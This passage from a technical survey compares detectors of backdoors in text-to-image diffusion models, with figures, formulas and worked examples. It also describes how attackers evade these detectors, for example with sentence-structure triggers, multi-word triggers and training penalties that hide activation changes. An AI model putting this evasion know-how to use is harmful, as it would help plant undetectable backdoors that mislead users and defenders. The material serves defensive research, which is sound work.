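FTT works on the whole-image attacks and is close to guessing on most of the others. CDA does better than FTT on all but one attack, with its largest gains on the style change and the sentence trigger. CDA's finer analysis improves on FTT by far more across these attacks than it did in the developers' own tests, but CDA still classified only 67.6% of the prompts correctly on average, compared with 60.4% for FTT.

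The attention maps show why. Xu, Zhong and colleagues compared them under four attacks in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, the paper that introduces GrainPS. Under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, the words' maps were highly consistent with one another. Under EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor, the maps looked like those of a clean prompt, except that the trigger "beautiful cat" was linked to the substituted object. The assimilation phenomenon is thus another form of trigger dominance, visible inside the model instead of in the finished images.

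One later result conflicts with this account. In the NDDL paper, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 85.8% for T2IShield on EvilEdit and 84.6% on BadT2I, but don't specify which of its two tests they used. They took their prompts from DiffusionDB, which T2IShield's developers had used to set up their tests, and ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4. Either difference may matter, but neither obviously explains a gap of almost 30 points on EvilEdit. In the SET paper, Li and colleagues used MS-COCO captions, as Zhai's team did, and found that both tests did worse than chance on EvilEdit, at 36.3% and 45.0%. A deployer should not rely on T2IShield against attacks that swap one object.

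### Dynamic Attention Analysis: how fast attention moves

T2IShield averages the attention maps over time, which discards information about how they change. The same team developed a second detector that analyzes these changes, described in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published in IEEE TPAMI in 2026).

DAA focuses on the end token, a marker that the text encoder places at the end of every prompt and whose vector summarises the whole prompt. In a benign generation, attention gradually moves from the end token to the important words, so the end token's map changes faster than the average map, but in a triggered generation it changes more slowly. The researchers suggest that the backdoor forces the model to follow a fixed pattern, which delays the spread of attention to the other words. When they used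 the start token or all tokens instead, the average AUROC fell from above 86% to between 64% and 68%.

DAA-I, the independent variant, treats each token's map separately. It measures how much the map of token i changes between one step and the next:

Δᵢ(t) = ‖Mᵢ(t + 1) − Mᵢ(t)‖

DAA-I then subtracts the average change in the other tokens' maps from the change in the end token's map, and adds up the differences over a few early steps. If the end token's map changes by 0.005 in one step and the others change by 0.003 on average, that step adds 0.002 to the score. Triggered prompts mostly score below zero and benign ones above it. It flags any prompt that scores 0.00048 or lower.

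DAA-S, the graph-based variant, takes account of how the maps relate to one another. It treats every token as a node in a graph and connects each pair of tokens with a weight Wᵢⱼ, which is close to 1 if their maps are similar and close to 0 if they are not. Each token has a state xᵢ, which changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵢ + c Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The first term makes the state decay, and the researchers set the decay rate ten times higher for the end token than for the others. The second term pulls the state towards those of tokens with similar maps, with a strength c that they set to 1. DAA-S solves these equations numerically and then calculates the same kind of score as DAA-I, using the states instead of the maps. The researchers prove that the states always settle, but this does not show that the equations separate triggered prompts from benign ones.

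Unlike T2IShield, both DAA variants can stop early because attention changes most in roughly the first ten steps. Wang and colleagues timed all four tests on an RTX 4090.

| Test | Denoising steps | Analysis | Total time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 50 | 0.09 ms | 3.18 s |
| CDA | 50 | 12.59 ms | 3.21 s |
| DAA-I | 5 | 0.27 ms | 0.32 s |
| DAA-S | 6 | 39.06 ms | 0.41 s |

The analysis in DAA-S is more than a hundred times slower than in DAA-I because it solves the equations, but the whole check takes only 0.09 seconds longer, and part of that is the additional denoising step.

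### What DAA gains in accuracy

Wang and colleagues built 30 backdoored models, six for each of five attacks. For each attack, they used four models to choose thresholds and early steps, and the other two for testing. They kept only triggered prompts that produced the attacker's target, and made the benign prompts by deleting the triggers.

DAA-S averaged an F1 of 79.5% and DAA-I 74.6%, compared with 41.5% for FTT and 37.5% for CDA. This comparison favours DAA because it was trained on examples of all five attacks, while T2IShield kept its old threshold of 2.5 and a pre-trained CDA classifier. The gap is much smaller on AUROC, which needs no threshold. DAA-S scored 87.7% and DAA-I 86.2%, against 80.0% for FTT and 78.3% for CDA.

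Li and colleagues later tested all four while evaluating SET. Each cell in the next table gives the figure from DAA's developers first, then the one from the SET paper. Both teams also tested the stealthy attack IBA, which a later section covers.

| AUROC | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 100% / 100% | 89% / 73% | 60% / 72% | 57% / 36% |
| CDA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 96% | 50% / 100% | 64% / 45% |
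| DAA-I | 98% / 84% | 99% / 75% | 60% / 88% | 78% / 79% |
| DAA-S | 100% / 96% | 99% / 82% | 61% / 97% | 80% / 77% |

EvilEdit is the only attack in the table on which both variants of DAA clearly beat T2IShield in both tests. This fits DAA's design, which does not require the trigger to take over every other word's attention map. On VillanDiffusion, the two tests rank the methods differently, with CDA well ahead of DAA-S in the later one. The results differ most on BadT2I. The DAA paper used the version that swaps objects, and if the SET paper used a different one, that could explain some of the gap.

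The graph improves the average AUROC by 1.5 points in the developers' tests and by 6.5 points in the SET paper's, from 79.5% to 86.0%. That improvement is worth the added time, which is less than a tenth of a second. The bigger drawback is that DAA-S needs more careful set-up. When the developers started it at the third recorded step and lengthened the span from five steps to six, its F1 on the training prompts fell from 79% to 0.1%. DAA-I's F1 stayed between about 79% and 83% for nearly every choice of steps.

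DAA-S also depends more than DAA-I on which attack supplies the training examples. It reached an average AUROC of about 90% over all five attacks when trained on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion alone, but did worse than DAA-I when trained on any one of the other three. DAA-I, the simpler variant, may therefore be the better choice for a deployer who cannot check the settings against examples of several attacks.

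The developers also tried to evade DAA by altering EvilEdit to ignore the end token when planting the backdoor, which should leave that token's attention undisturbed. DAA-S's AUROC fell only from 86.0% to 82.8%, while the attack's success rate dropped from 80% to 56%.

### GrainPS: comparing each word with its normal meaning

Xu and colleagues presented GrainPS at the IJCAI conference in 2025. It assumes that a trigger distorts at least one object word, such as "cat", but not necessarily the whole image. To find the distortion, it checks whether the information an object word contributes to cross-attention still matches the word's meaning.

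GrainPS identifies the object words in the prompt with a grammar-tagging program and pairs every word with every object word. For the pair "beautiful cat", it runs "beautiful cat" and "cat" separately through the text encoder, calculates the keys and values that each sends to the cross-attention layers, and averages their similarity over the layers. In a clean model the keys and values are very similar, because both phrases describe a cat. In a model backdoored with EvilEdit, adding "beautiful" moves them far from those for "cat".

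Some harmless words also change a meaning considerably. A motorcycle store, for example, is quite different from a store in general. GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, assigns to the same two phrases:

score = similarity in cross-attention − similarity in BERT

A strongly negative score means the image model separates the phrases much more than ordinary language use would justify. GrainPS sets its threshold, about −0.29, from benign captions alone, and the value hardly changed between ten captions and 10,000. It flags a prompt if one word causes too many mismatches, counting mismatches between neighbouring words double. That word is the suspected trigger, so no separate search is needed.

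These calculations don't require generating an image, because the keys and values depend only on the text and the model's weights. GrainPS only has to run the text encoder and BERT on many short phrases, so it should be much faster than a full generation. Yet Xu and colleagues report 11.8 seconds per prompt, only slightly less than the 13.1 seconds for T2IShield, while UFID took 18.7. They do not name the hardware or time the steps separately, so the low overhead of GrainPS has so far been inferred from its formulas rather than measured.

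GrainPS's accuracy is more convincing. On MS-COCO captions, it had an F1 of 96.7% on Rickrolling, 93.1% on VillanDiffusion, 88.4% on the personalisation backdoor and 86.9% on EvilEdit. T2IShield's F1 was only 20.4% on the personalisation backdoor and 36.0% on EvilEdit. About one in six of the prompts that GrainPS flagged on EvilEdit were benign.

However, all four attacks suit the method because their triggers fit into a pair of words. A sentence trigger such as "I like this photo." doesn't fit into a pair, and GrainPS removes a trigger hidden in the sentence structure when it splits the prompt. The tests also included no attack that changes only the style or adds a patch, where the object words may keep their normal meaning.

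### Why these tests do not carry over to diffusion transformers

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a UNet, a network that shrinks the image array in stages and then enlarges it. Its cross-attention layers take text and image as separate inputs, so each word has its own attention map, which T2IShield and DAA can read directly.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a diffusion transformer instead of a UNet. It joins the word tokens and image regions into a single sequence, in which every token can attend to every other. Zhai and colleagues marked T2IShield as not applicable to this model because the method requires a UNet's attention maps.

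A programmer could still extract the part of each layer in which image regions draw on words, but the values would not be comparable to those from a UNet, because each region now divides its attention between the words and all the other regions. Thresholds from a UNet would no longer fit, and CDA would need new training examples. The vectors for the words also absorb information from the image as they pass through the layers, which undermines GrainPS, whose shortcut depends on keys and values that come from the text alone. Attention-based detection can be adapted in principle, since NDDL, which combines measurements of attention, the image and the predicted noise, runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

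## NaviT2I: masking each word at the first denoising step

DAA saves time by following one generation for only five or six steps. NaviT2I stops after the first step, but it runs that step once for the original prompt and again for each copy with one word masked. If masking one word changes the activity inside the denoiser far more than masking the others, that word may be a trigger. Zhai and colleagues presented the method in October 2025 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference.

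### What masking a trigger does to the denoiser

A neural network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number known as its activation. To see how strongly a word affects the denoiser, Zhai and colleagues began with neuron coverage, a measure from software testing. It is the share of all neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold. They masked one token at a time and recorded how much the coverage changed at each denoising step. They did this in three situations:

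- masking the trigger in a triggered prompt;
- masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt;
- masking a word in a benign prompt.

The researchers tested four backdoored models, one each for Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit, and averaged the results over 500 prompts. If a trigger had several tokens, they masked only one.

On all four models, masking the trigger changed the coverage much more than masking a word in a benign prompt. The difference was most noticeable in the first steps, so the researchers named the pattern Early-step Activation Variation. The pattern was clearer for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion than for BadT2I and EvilEdit.

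The effect of masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt depended on the attack. Under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, neuron coverage hardly changed because the trigger already determined the whole image, a pattern called trigger dominance. Under BadT2I and EvilEdit, the other words still had an effect. NaviT2I does not depend on trigger dominance, because it needs only one word with unusually large influence, and a trigger can have that even when the rest of the prompt works normally.

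The averages over 500 prompts differ clearly, but neuron coverage is much less reliable for classifying a single prompt. Scoring each prompt by the largest change in coverage from masking any one token gave an average AUROC of only 71.1% over eight attacks. Coverage without any masking did little better than guessing, at 54.5%. Neuron coverage is crude because it records only whether each neuron is above the threshold, so NaviT2I uses the size of the change in each layer's output instead.

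### Why the first step

The researchers also tested how much the early steps matter by switching prompts partway through a 50-step generation. The two prompts were the same caption with and without the trigger. The finished image matched whichever prompt came first, even if that prompt controlled fewer of the steps.

The researchers tested BadT2I's invisible-character trigger with the caption "A dog is laying next to a couch". If the trigger was present at the start, the backdoor took effect even after they switched to the clean caption. Adding the trigger later, after starting with the clean caption, did not activate the backdoor. Rickrolling behaved the same way on a caption about a pizza. The paper shows only one caption for each attack, so the experiment illustrates the effect but does not measure its reliability.

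Theorem 4.1 in the paper offers a mathematical reason. Let x_t be the partly denoised array, σ_t the amount of noise still in it, and ε(x_t, t, c) the noise that the denoiser predicts for prompt c. The index t runs backwards, so it is large at the first denoising step and small at the last. For any two prompts c and c′, the theorem limits how far the predictions can differ:

‖ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, c′)‖₂ ≤ O((1/α) · exp(−1/(2σ_t²)))

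The O means "up to a constant factor". The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The denoiser is perfectly trained, so its prediction error is as low as possible.
2. The images come from a discrete distribution, which the proof treats as a finite set.
3. No prompt makes any image in the set impossible or certain. Formally, there is some α > 0 such that α ≤ p(x|c) ≤ 1 − α for every image x and prompt c.

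The paper describes the third assumption as a condition on p(c|x), the probability of the prompt given the image, but its formula and proof use p(x|c), the probability of the image given the prompt.

The exponential term shrinks quickly as the noise disappears, from 0.61 when σ_t is 1 to 0.14 when σ_t is 0.5 and about 0.000004 when σ_t is 0.2. According to the proof, once little noise remains, the array is much closer to one image in the set than to any other, so a perfect denoiser moves towards that image whatever the prompt. While the noise is heavy, many images are plausible, and the prompt can affect which one the denoiser moves towards. The researchers report that in practice the predictions for different prompts reach a cosine similarity above 0.9999 after eight steps.

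The theorem supports looking early, but the evidence that triggers stand out from other words at the first step is entirely experimental. The theorem applies equally to any two prompts, whether they differ by a trigger or by the colour of a couch. It also gives only an upper limit, which forces the difference to be small in the late steps but does not guarantee a large difference in the early ones. Finally, it concerns the denoiser's output, whereas NaviT2I measures activations in the layers that lead to that output.

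The assumptions are also a poor match for real models. In a set of a million images, the probabilities for a given prompt must add up to one, so α can be at most one in a million and 1/α is at least a million. Even at σ_t = 0.2, where the exponential term is tiny, multiplying it by a million still gives almost 4. If a backdoor trigger makes one fixed picture certain, as VillanDiffusion aims to do, the third assumption is false.

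NaviT2I's AUROC gradually declined when it was run at later steps of a 50-step generation. Later steps also require more computation, because every masked copy has to go through all the steps before them. Checking seven versions of a prompt at the fifth step would take 35 denoiser passes, compared with seven at the first step. In these tests, the first step therefore required the least computation and gave the most accurate results, although later work found that early steps can be the least informative (see "NDDL: checking the middle of the generation").

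### How NaviT2I scores a prompt

The method has six steps.

1. Set aside the stopwords, which are very common words such as "a", "on" and "the". This leaves K tokens to test.
2. Make K copies of the prompt. In each copy, replace one of the K tokens with a padding token, the blank filler that the text encoder uses for unused positions.
3. Run the text encoder and the first denoising step on the original prompt and on every copy, always starting from the same random noise. Record the output of each layer of the denoiser.
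4. For each copy, add up how much the layer outputs differ from those for the original prompt. This is the activation change.
5. Divide the activation change by the distance that masking the token moved the text encoder's output.
6. Divide the largest of the K ratios by the mean of the lower ones. Flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold calculated from benign prompts (see "Thresholds, false alarms and what to do with a flagged prompt").

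Using the same noise in step 3 ensures that only the text differs between the runs at the first denoising step. From the second denoising step onwards, the arrays would differ as well.

NaviT2I skips stopwords because the researchers think words that appear in so many benign prompts would make poor triggers. A backdoor that activated on "the", for example, would soon be noticed. But an unusual sequence of stopwords could be rare enough to serve as a trigger, and NaviT2I would not mask any of the words in it. None of the attacks in the paper uses such a trigger.

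Step 4 treats two types of layer differently. The linear layers, which include those that compute attention, output a grid of N rows with d numbers each. If A(c) is the output for the original prompt and A(cₖ) the output for the copy with token k masked, the change in that layer is the average absolute difference between the two grids:

δ(c, cₖ) = (1/(N · d)) · Σ |A(c) − A(cₖ)|

A convolutional layer, which processes small neighbourhoods of the image, outputs a stack of two-dimensional maps. NaviT2I reduces each map to its average and then takes the mean absolute difference between the averages. The total activation change is the sum over all layers.

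With T(c) as the text encoder's output for prompt c, steps 5 and 6 are

Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / ‖T(c) − T(cₖ)‖₂

S = max(V) / mean(V′)

where V contains the K ratios and V′ contains only those below the 75th percentile.

The division in step 5 corrects for how much each word contributes to the prompt's meaning. Masking "dog" in a prompt about a dog on a couch should change the activations a lot because it removes the main subject, but it should also change the text encoder's output a lot, so the ratio stays moderate. A trigger such as an invisible character contributes almost no ordinary meaning, so a large activation change from masking it is suspicious.

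This reasoning fits backdoors in the denoiser better than backdoors in the text encoder. Rickrolling changes the text encoder's output, so masking its trigger could move that output a long way and reduce the ratio. The correction might therefore have hidden the trigger, but it evidently did not, since NaviT2I detected both versions of Rickrolling almost perfectly. The researchers did not test the score without the correction, so how much it helps or harms detection of each attack is unknown.

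### A worked example

Suppose a model contains the EvilEdit backdoor that turns a "beautiful cat" into a zebra, and a user enters "beautiful cat sleeping on a red velvet sofa". After NaviT2I sets aside "on" and "a", six words remain. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Masked word | Activation change | Shift in text encoder's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 1.8 | 6 | 0.30 |
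| cat | 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 |
| sleeping | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 |
| red | 0.4 | 5 | 0.08 |
| velvet | 0.6 | 5 | 0.12 |
| sofa | 0.8 | 8 | 0.10 |

The backdoor needs both "beautiful" and "cat", so masking either word turns it off and changes the activations considerably. Masking "cat" causes the larger raw change, but "cat" also carries more meaning, so "beautiful" has the higher ratio of change to meaning.

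The 75th percentile of the six ratios is about 0.22, which excludes 0.25 and 0.30. The mean of the other four is 0.10, so the score is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3.0.

For "fluffy cat sleeping on a red velvet sofa", which contains no trigger, the six ratios might be 0.12, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.13. Excluding the two highest again gives a mean of 0.10, so the score is 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. A threshold of 2 would flag the first prompt and pass the second. Each check would take seven denoiser passes, one for the original prompt and six for the copies.

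The example also shows why the mean leaves out the highest ratios. If it left out only the maximum, the 0.25 for "cat" would raise the mean to 0.13 and lower the score from 3.0 to 2.3. The choice made little difference in the researchers' tests, where the average AUROC was 96.0% with all the ratios in the mean, 96.2% without the maximum, and 96.3% with the 75th-percentile rule.

### Accuracy by attack

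Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I on the same eight attacks and MS-COCO captions they used for UFID and T2IShield. They then repeated the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, with captions from Flickr, another collection of captioned photographs. For EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor, which need captions about cats or cars, they changed the model but kept the MS-COCO captions.

| Attack | What changes | AUROC, first test | Accuracy, first test | AUROC, second test |
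|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Whole image | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Whole image | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Whole image | 98.9% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Style | 99.8% | 91.8% | 99.6% |
| Personalisation backdoor | One object | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | A patch | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.8% |
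| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | A patch | 89.7% | 79.2% | 95.1% |
| EvilEdit | One object | 85.5% | 71.7% | 84.5% |
| Average | | 96.3% | 89.3% | 97.0% |

In the first test, NaviT2I's average AUROC is 18 points above that of CDA, the better of T2IShield's two detection methods, and 27 points above UFID's. About three-quarters of the gain comes from the four attacks that change only a patch or one object. UFID did just as well as NaviT2I on VillanDiffusion with the trigger "mignneko". On the personalisation backdoor, none of the older methods exceeded 68.5%, while NaviT2I reached 99.8%.

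NaviT2I performed worst against EvilEdit in both tests. It classified 71.7% of the prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, even though all the triggered prompts had set off the backdoor. The attack may be harder to detect because "beautiful" and "cat" are both ordinary words that affect the image anyway, and because the backdoor changes only what the cat looks like.

The sentence trigger is the other weak point. Masking one word of "I like this photo." leaves most of the sentence in place. The backdoor also activated on 7% of benign prompts, which suggests that it did not always need the full sentence, so masking a single word would not reliably turn it off. AUROC was higher on Flickr captions, at 95.1%, so the result also depends on the model and the prompts.

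Accuracy is lower than AUROC for every attack, and the gap is almost 9 points even for the whole-image version of Rickrolling. As with UFID, the threshold calculated from benign prompts was far from the best one. Other teams that tested NaviT2I got different figures, which the section on thresholds compares.

### Which layers carry the signal

T2IShield and DAA use only attention maps. To find out whether NaviT2I gains anything from the rest of the network, the researchers tested it on three attacks, using different groups of layers. The denoiser shrinks the array in its down blocks, processes it at its smallest size in the middle block, and enlarges it again in its up blocks.

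| Layers | BadT2I, invisible character | EvilEdit | Average, including VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down blocks | 75.9% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Middle block | 96.6% | 76.3% | 90.9% |
| Up blocks | 96.7% | 84.5% | 93.7% |
| Attention layers only | 94.8% | 87.2% | 94.0% |
| Convolutional layers only | 97.9% | 82.6% | 93.5% |
| All layers | 97.0% | 85.5% | 94.1% |

NaviT2I scored 99.9% on VillanDiffusion with "mignneko" whichever layers it used. EvilEdit, which alters the cross-attention matrices, is easiest to detect in the down blocks and the attention layers, whereas BadT2I, which retrains the denoiser, is much harder to detect in the down blocks than in the rest of the network. A defender does not know which attack to expect, so using all the layers is a sensible compromise.

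Using only the attention layers, NaviT2I still came within 0.1 points of the full method on average. Its advantage over T2IShield therefore comes mainly from using masking to compare each word with the others, which T2IShield does not do, rather than from examining more of the network.

Measuring the change in activations also works much better than measuring the activations themselves. BadActs, a detector for backdoored text classifiers, looks for prompts with unusual activations. When the researchers applied it to four of the image attacks, its average AUROC was 60.7%, compared with 95.3% for NaviT2I. On BadT2I's invisible character, its AUROC was only 2.0%, so BadActs scored almost every triggered prompt as more normal than almost every clean one. The activations of these triggered prompts were more tightly clustered than those of clean prompts, while BadActs relies on the opposite pattern.

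### Cost per prompt

A check with NaviT2I takes K + 1 runs of the text encoder and K + 1 denoiser passes. It never uses the image decoder, because it needs no finished picture. The time is therefore roughly

(K + 1) × (time for the text encoder + time for one denoiser pass)

MS-COCO captions contain about six tokens that are not stopwords, so the check takes about seven passes. T2IShield takes 50 and UFID takes 200. NaviT2I averaged 1.24 seconds per prompt over 100 prompts on an RTX 3090.

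According to the paper's introduction, NaviT2I needs 7% to 14% of the computation of an ordinary generation. The upper figure matches the number of passes, seven instead of 50. The measured time was slightly higher, at 16.7% of the time taken by FTT, which spends almost all its time on one generation without the image decoder. NaviT2I averaged 0.18 seconds per pass and FTT 0.15, possibly because NaviT2I has to run the text encoder for every copy and compare the outputs of all the layers.

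Unlike UFID and T2IShield, NaviT2I takes longer for longer prompts. Flickr captions average 10.3 tokens to test, so the check takes about 11 passes. Most of the saving can disappear if prompts are much longer or the model generates an image in only a few steps (see "How the computational overhead is counted").

NaviT2I's passes are independent, so a GPU with enough memory could run them as a single batch, which would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation. DAA uses a similar number of passes, but they are successive steps of one generation and must run in order.

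### Attempts to evade detection

An attacker who knows that NaviT2I masks one token at a time could spread the trigger over several words so that no single word has much effect. Several of the eight attacks already use multi-token triggers, and the researchers cite two of them as evidence that the method still works. NaviT2I detected "mignneko", which the text encoder splits into two tokens, with an AUROC of 99.9%, and the four-word sentence with an AUROC of 89.7%.

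Zhai and colleagues give two reasons why longer triggers do not defeat the method. A long trigger's influence still tends to be concentrated in a few tokens. Attackers also usually require all of the trigger's tokens to appear together, so that ordinary prompts do not activate the backdoor by accident. Masking any one token then disables the whole trigger, which produces the kind of large change that NaviT2I detects.

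The second reason depends on the attacker wanting a precise trigger. A trigger that still works when any one word is missing would be harder to detect by masking single words, but it would also be more likely to activate by accident. The researchers make a similar point about the sentence trigger, arguing that a backdoor that activates on 7% of benign prompts is not stealthy enough to be practical. This is a fair argument when the backdoor adds a visible patch, which users would probably report, but a weaker one when it makes a subtle change that they might mistake for an ordinary model error.

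A second strategy is to use no trigger word. The researchers tried a writing style instead, using a paraphrasing program to rewrite captions in the style of the Bible and training a backdoor on them with BadT2I's method. The backdoor activated on only 28.5% of prompts in that style and also on 16.3% of benign ones, so the researchers did not report an AUROC.

The NaviT2I paper suggests that the denoiser takes in text through fairly simple cross-attention and may be unable to pick up a feature as diffuse as style. A failed attack provides no evidence about the detector, because there was no working backdoor to detect. The paper also leaves out triggers based on sentence structure, on the grounds that the sentences they require are rare in image captions. IBA later showed that such a trigger can work, and NaviT2I is much weaker against it (see "SET: rescaling attention over the first five steps").

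The third strategy targets the measurement itself. During training, the attacker adds a penalty for any difference in activations between a benign prompt c and its triggered version c′:

training loss = ordinary BadT2I loss + w × δ(c, c′)

The weight w determines how strongly training pushes the activations to stay alike. The researchers tried eight values from 250 down to 10⁻¹⁰. At 10⁻⁵ and above, the model produced noise. The next table gives the results for the smaller weights. A lower FID means more realistic images.

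| Weight w | FID | Backdoor activates on triggered prompts | Backdoor activates on benign prompts | NaviT2I's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 13.0 | 98% | 0% | 97.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 13.1 | 100% | 0% | 95.7% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 13.2 | 100% | 0% | 93.6% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 15.0 | 42% | 13% | 81.2% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.8 | 38% | 24% | not reported |

The researchers conclude that the attack is ineffective because any penalty strong enough to hide the trigger also ruins the backdoor. Their results mostly support this, but at a penalty weight of 10⁻⁹ the backdoor works almost as well as before and the detector's AUROC still drops by 3.4 points. The backdoor no longer works at the next weight they tested, 10⁻⁸, so an attacker could search between the two for the largest weight at which it does.

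The penalty is also crude because it reduces only the total activation change, which is one part of the score. NaviT2I compares the most influential token with the others, so an attacker could instead try to make ordinary words more influential, which would lower the score without weakening the trigger. The researchers did not test this approach, which might also damage the model's normal images.

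### Results on a diffusion transformer

NaviT2I needs the outputs of a network's layers, but the layers can be arranged in any way. So unlike T2IShield, it can run on the diffusion transformer in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers planted both versions of Rickrolling in this model.

| Attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | 99.9% | 88.7% |
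| Rickrolling, target attribute | 82.8% | 74.3% |

The whole-image version is as easy to detect as it was on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The AUROC for the style-changing version is 17 points lower than it was on that model, but still far above UFID's 54.5%.

Both backdoors were in the text encoder, so the transformer was clean. The results show that a clean transformer reacts visibly to altered input from a tampered text encoder. They leave open whether NaviT2I would detect a backdoor in the transformer's own weights, like those BadT2I and EvilEdit plant in the UNet, the older type of denoiser. At the time of the tests, all existing attacks targeted models with a UNet, so the researchers had no ready-made attack on a transformer's weights.

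## SET: rescaling attention over the first five steps

NaviT2I works because most backdoors depend on a word or short phrase that influences the denoiser more than the rest of the prompt does. A backdoor triggered by word order lacks that signal. Li and colleagues designed SET, published in April 2026, to detect such attacks. SET rescales the model's attention by a known amount, measures how much the attention output changes, and checks whether ordinary prompts produce a similar change.

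### An attack without a trigger word

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA), whose trigger is a sentence structure. The same team developed T2IShield and DAA. IBA's main trigger places a phrase such as "in the yard" between the subject and the verb, a pattern that is rare in real prompts. "His dog in the yard barked at the man" sets off the backdoor, and the model produces the attacker's image. In an example from Wang and colleagues, "The child at table drew on big paper" contains a trigger, but the same words reordered as "The child drew on big paper at table" do not.

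Two features of the training make IBA hard to detect. The researchers swapped, added or deleted words in triggered sentences and taught the model to treat the results as benign, so that only the intact structure activates the backdoor. They also penalised differences between the attention maps of triggered and benign prompts, using the maps' covariance matrices. This is close to what CDA measures, the finer of T2IShield's two tests. Without the penalty, T2IShield's simpler test, FTT, caught nearly every triggered prompt.

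With the penalty, the attack succeeded on 97.5% of triggered prompts, while FTT flagged 3.0% of them, CDA 0.5% and UFID 0.75%. All three detectors flagged prompts more often on the clean model, at 9.6%, 6.3% and 15.4% respectively.

The design also suggests why two other detectors fail. UFID adds words to the prompt, which breaks the structure and turns the backdoor off. The original prompt then produces the attacker's image while the altered copies produce what the user asked for, so the set is more varied than a benign one. This would explain UFID's AUROC of 13.7% on IBA. NaviT2I relies on one word standing out, but if masking almost any word breaks the structure, many words have a similar influence. Its AUROC on IBA was 54.9%, close to chance.

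### Conflicting tests of the older detectors

Those two figures come from Li and colleagues' tests. The DAA paper had already reported much higher figures for several detectors on IBA.

| AUROC on IBA | DAA paper | SET paper |
|---|---|---|
| FTT | 94.1% | 40.9% |
| CDA | 81.5% | 5.5% |
| UFID | 65.6% | 13.7% |
| DAA-I | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| DAA-S | 97.5% | 78.3% |
| NaviT2I | not tested | 54.9% |
| SET | not tested | 92.9% |

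In the DAA paper, FTT ranked 94.1% of the pairs correctly, but its F1 was only 0.7% because its threshold was in the wrong place. IBA had kept the triggered prompts from crossing FTT's usual threshold, but it hadn't removed the trace that FTT measures.

CDA's AUROC of 5.5% means that it separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, so the score is not evidence that the trace has gone either. The test prompts may be partly responsible. The DAA team made its benign prompts by rewording the triggered ones, so both groups described the same scenes. Li and colleagues took benign prompts from MS-COCO and do not explain how they wrote the IBA prompts. If the IBA prompts came from another source, the detectors may have reacted to differences in subject or length as well as to the backdoor.

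Detection also depends on the attacker's choice of target image. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that CDA caught only 0.2% of triggered prompts from IBA, one of its comparison attacks, in the main test. When the target image showed a single thing, CDA caught 93.5%, with an accuracy of 83.0%.

NaviT2I flagged 83% of the triggered prompts in that paper's main test, but its accuracy was 49.5% on a set that was half benign. If both figures come from the same prompts, it also flagged about 84% of the benign ones.

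### How SET probes a prompt

SET multiplies the scores QKᵀ / √d in the cross-attention formula by a factor λ before the softmax:

R(λ) = softmax(λ · QKᵀ / √d) · V

When λ is 1, attention works normally. A smaller λ spreads attention more evenly over the words, and a larger λ concentrates it on the words with the highest scores.

1. Run the first five denoising steps normally and record the output of the cross-attention layers that divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid.
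2. Repeat the five steps with λ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 in turn.
3. For every factor, step and layer, calculate the mean squared difference between R(λ) and the normal output R(1).
4. Join these differences into one list of numbers, which describes how the prompt reacts to the disturbance.
5. Measure how far the list lies from those of benign prompts.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has five layers of the required size, so the list should contain 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 numbers. During the scaled runs, SET also multiplies the scores in the self-attention layers, where regions of the image draw on one another. This spreads the disturbance further through the network, but SET measures only cross-attention.

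### A two-word example

Li and colleagues explain the effect with one image region and two words. The words have attention scores a and b and values v₁ and v₂, which are single numbers here. If p₁ and p₂ are the two words' shares of attention, the output is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂. As λ moves away from 1, the output changes at the rate

p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

A backdoor can alter this rate by changing how evenly attention is spread across the words, how far apart their scores are, or how much their values differ.

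The paper gives the example only in symbols, so the numbers below are invented. Setting v₁ to 1 and v₂ to 0 makes the output equal to the first word's share of attention. In the benign prompt, the first word gets slightly more attention than the second. In the triggered prompt, the first word is a trigger and gets nearly all the attention.

| | Benign prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a and b | 2 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
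| Normal output | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Rate of change at λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Output at λ = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Squared difference at λ = 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.085 |
| Output at λ = 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared difference at λ = 7 | 0.072 | 0.0003 |

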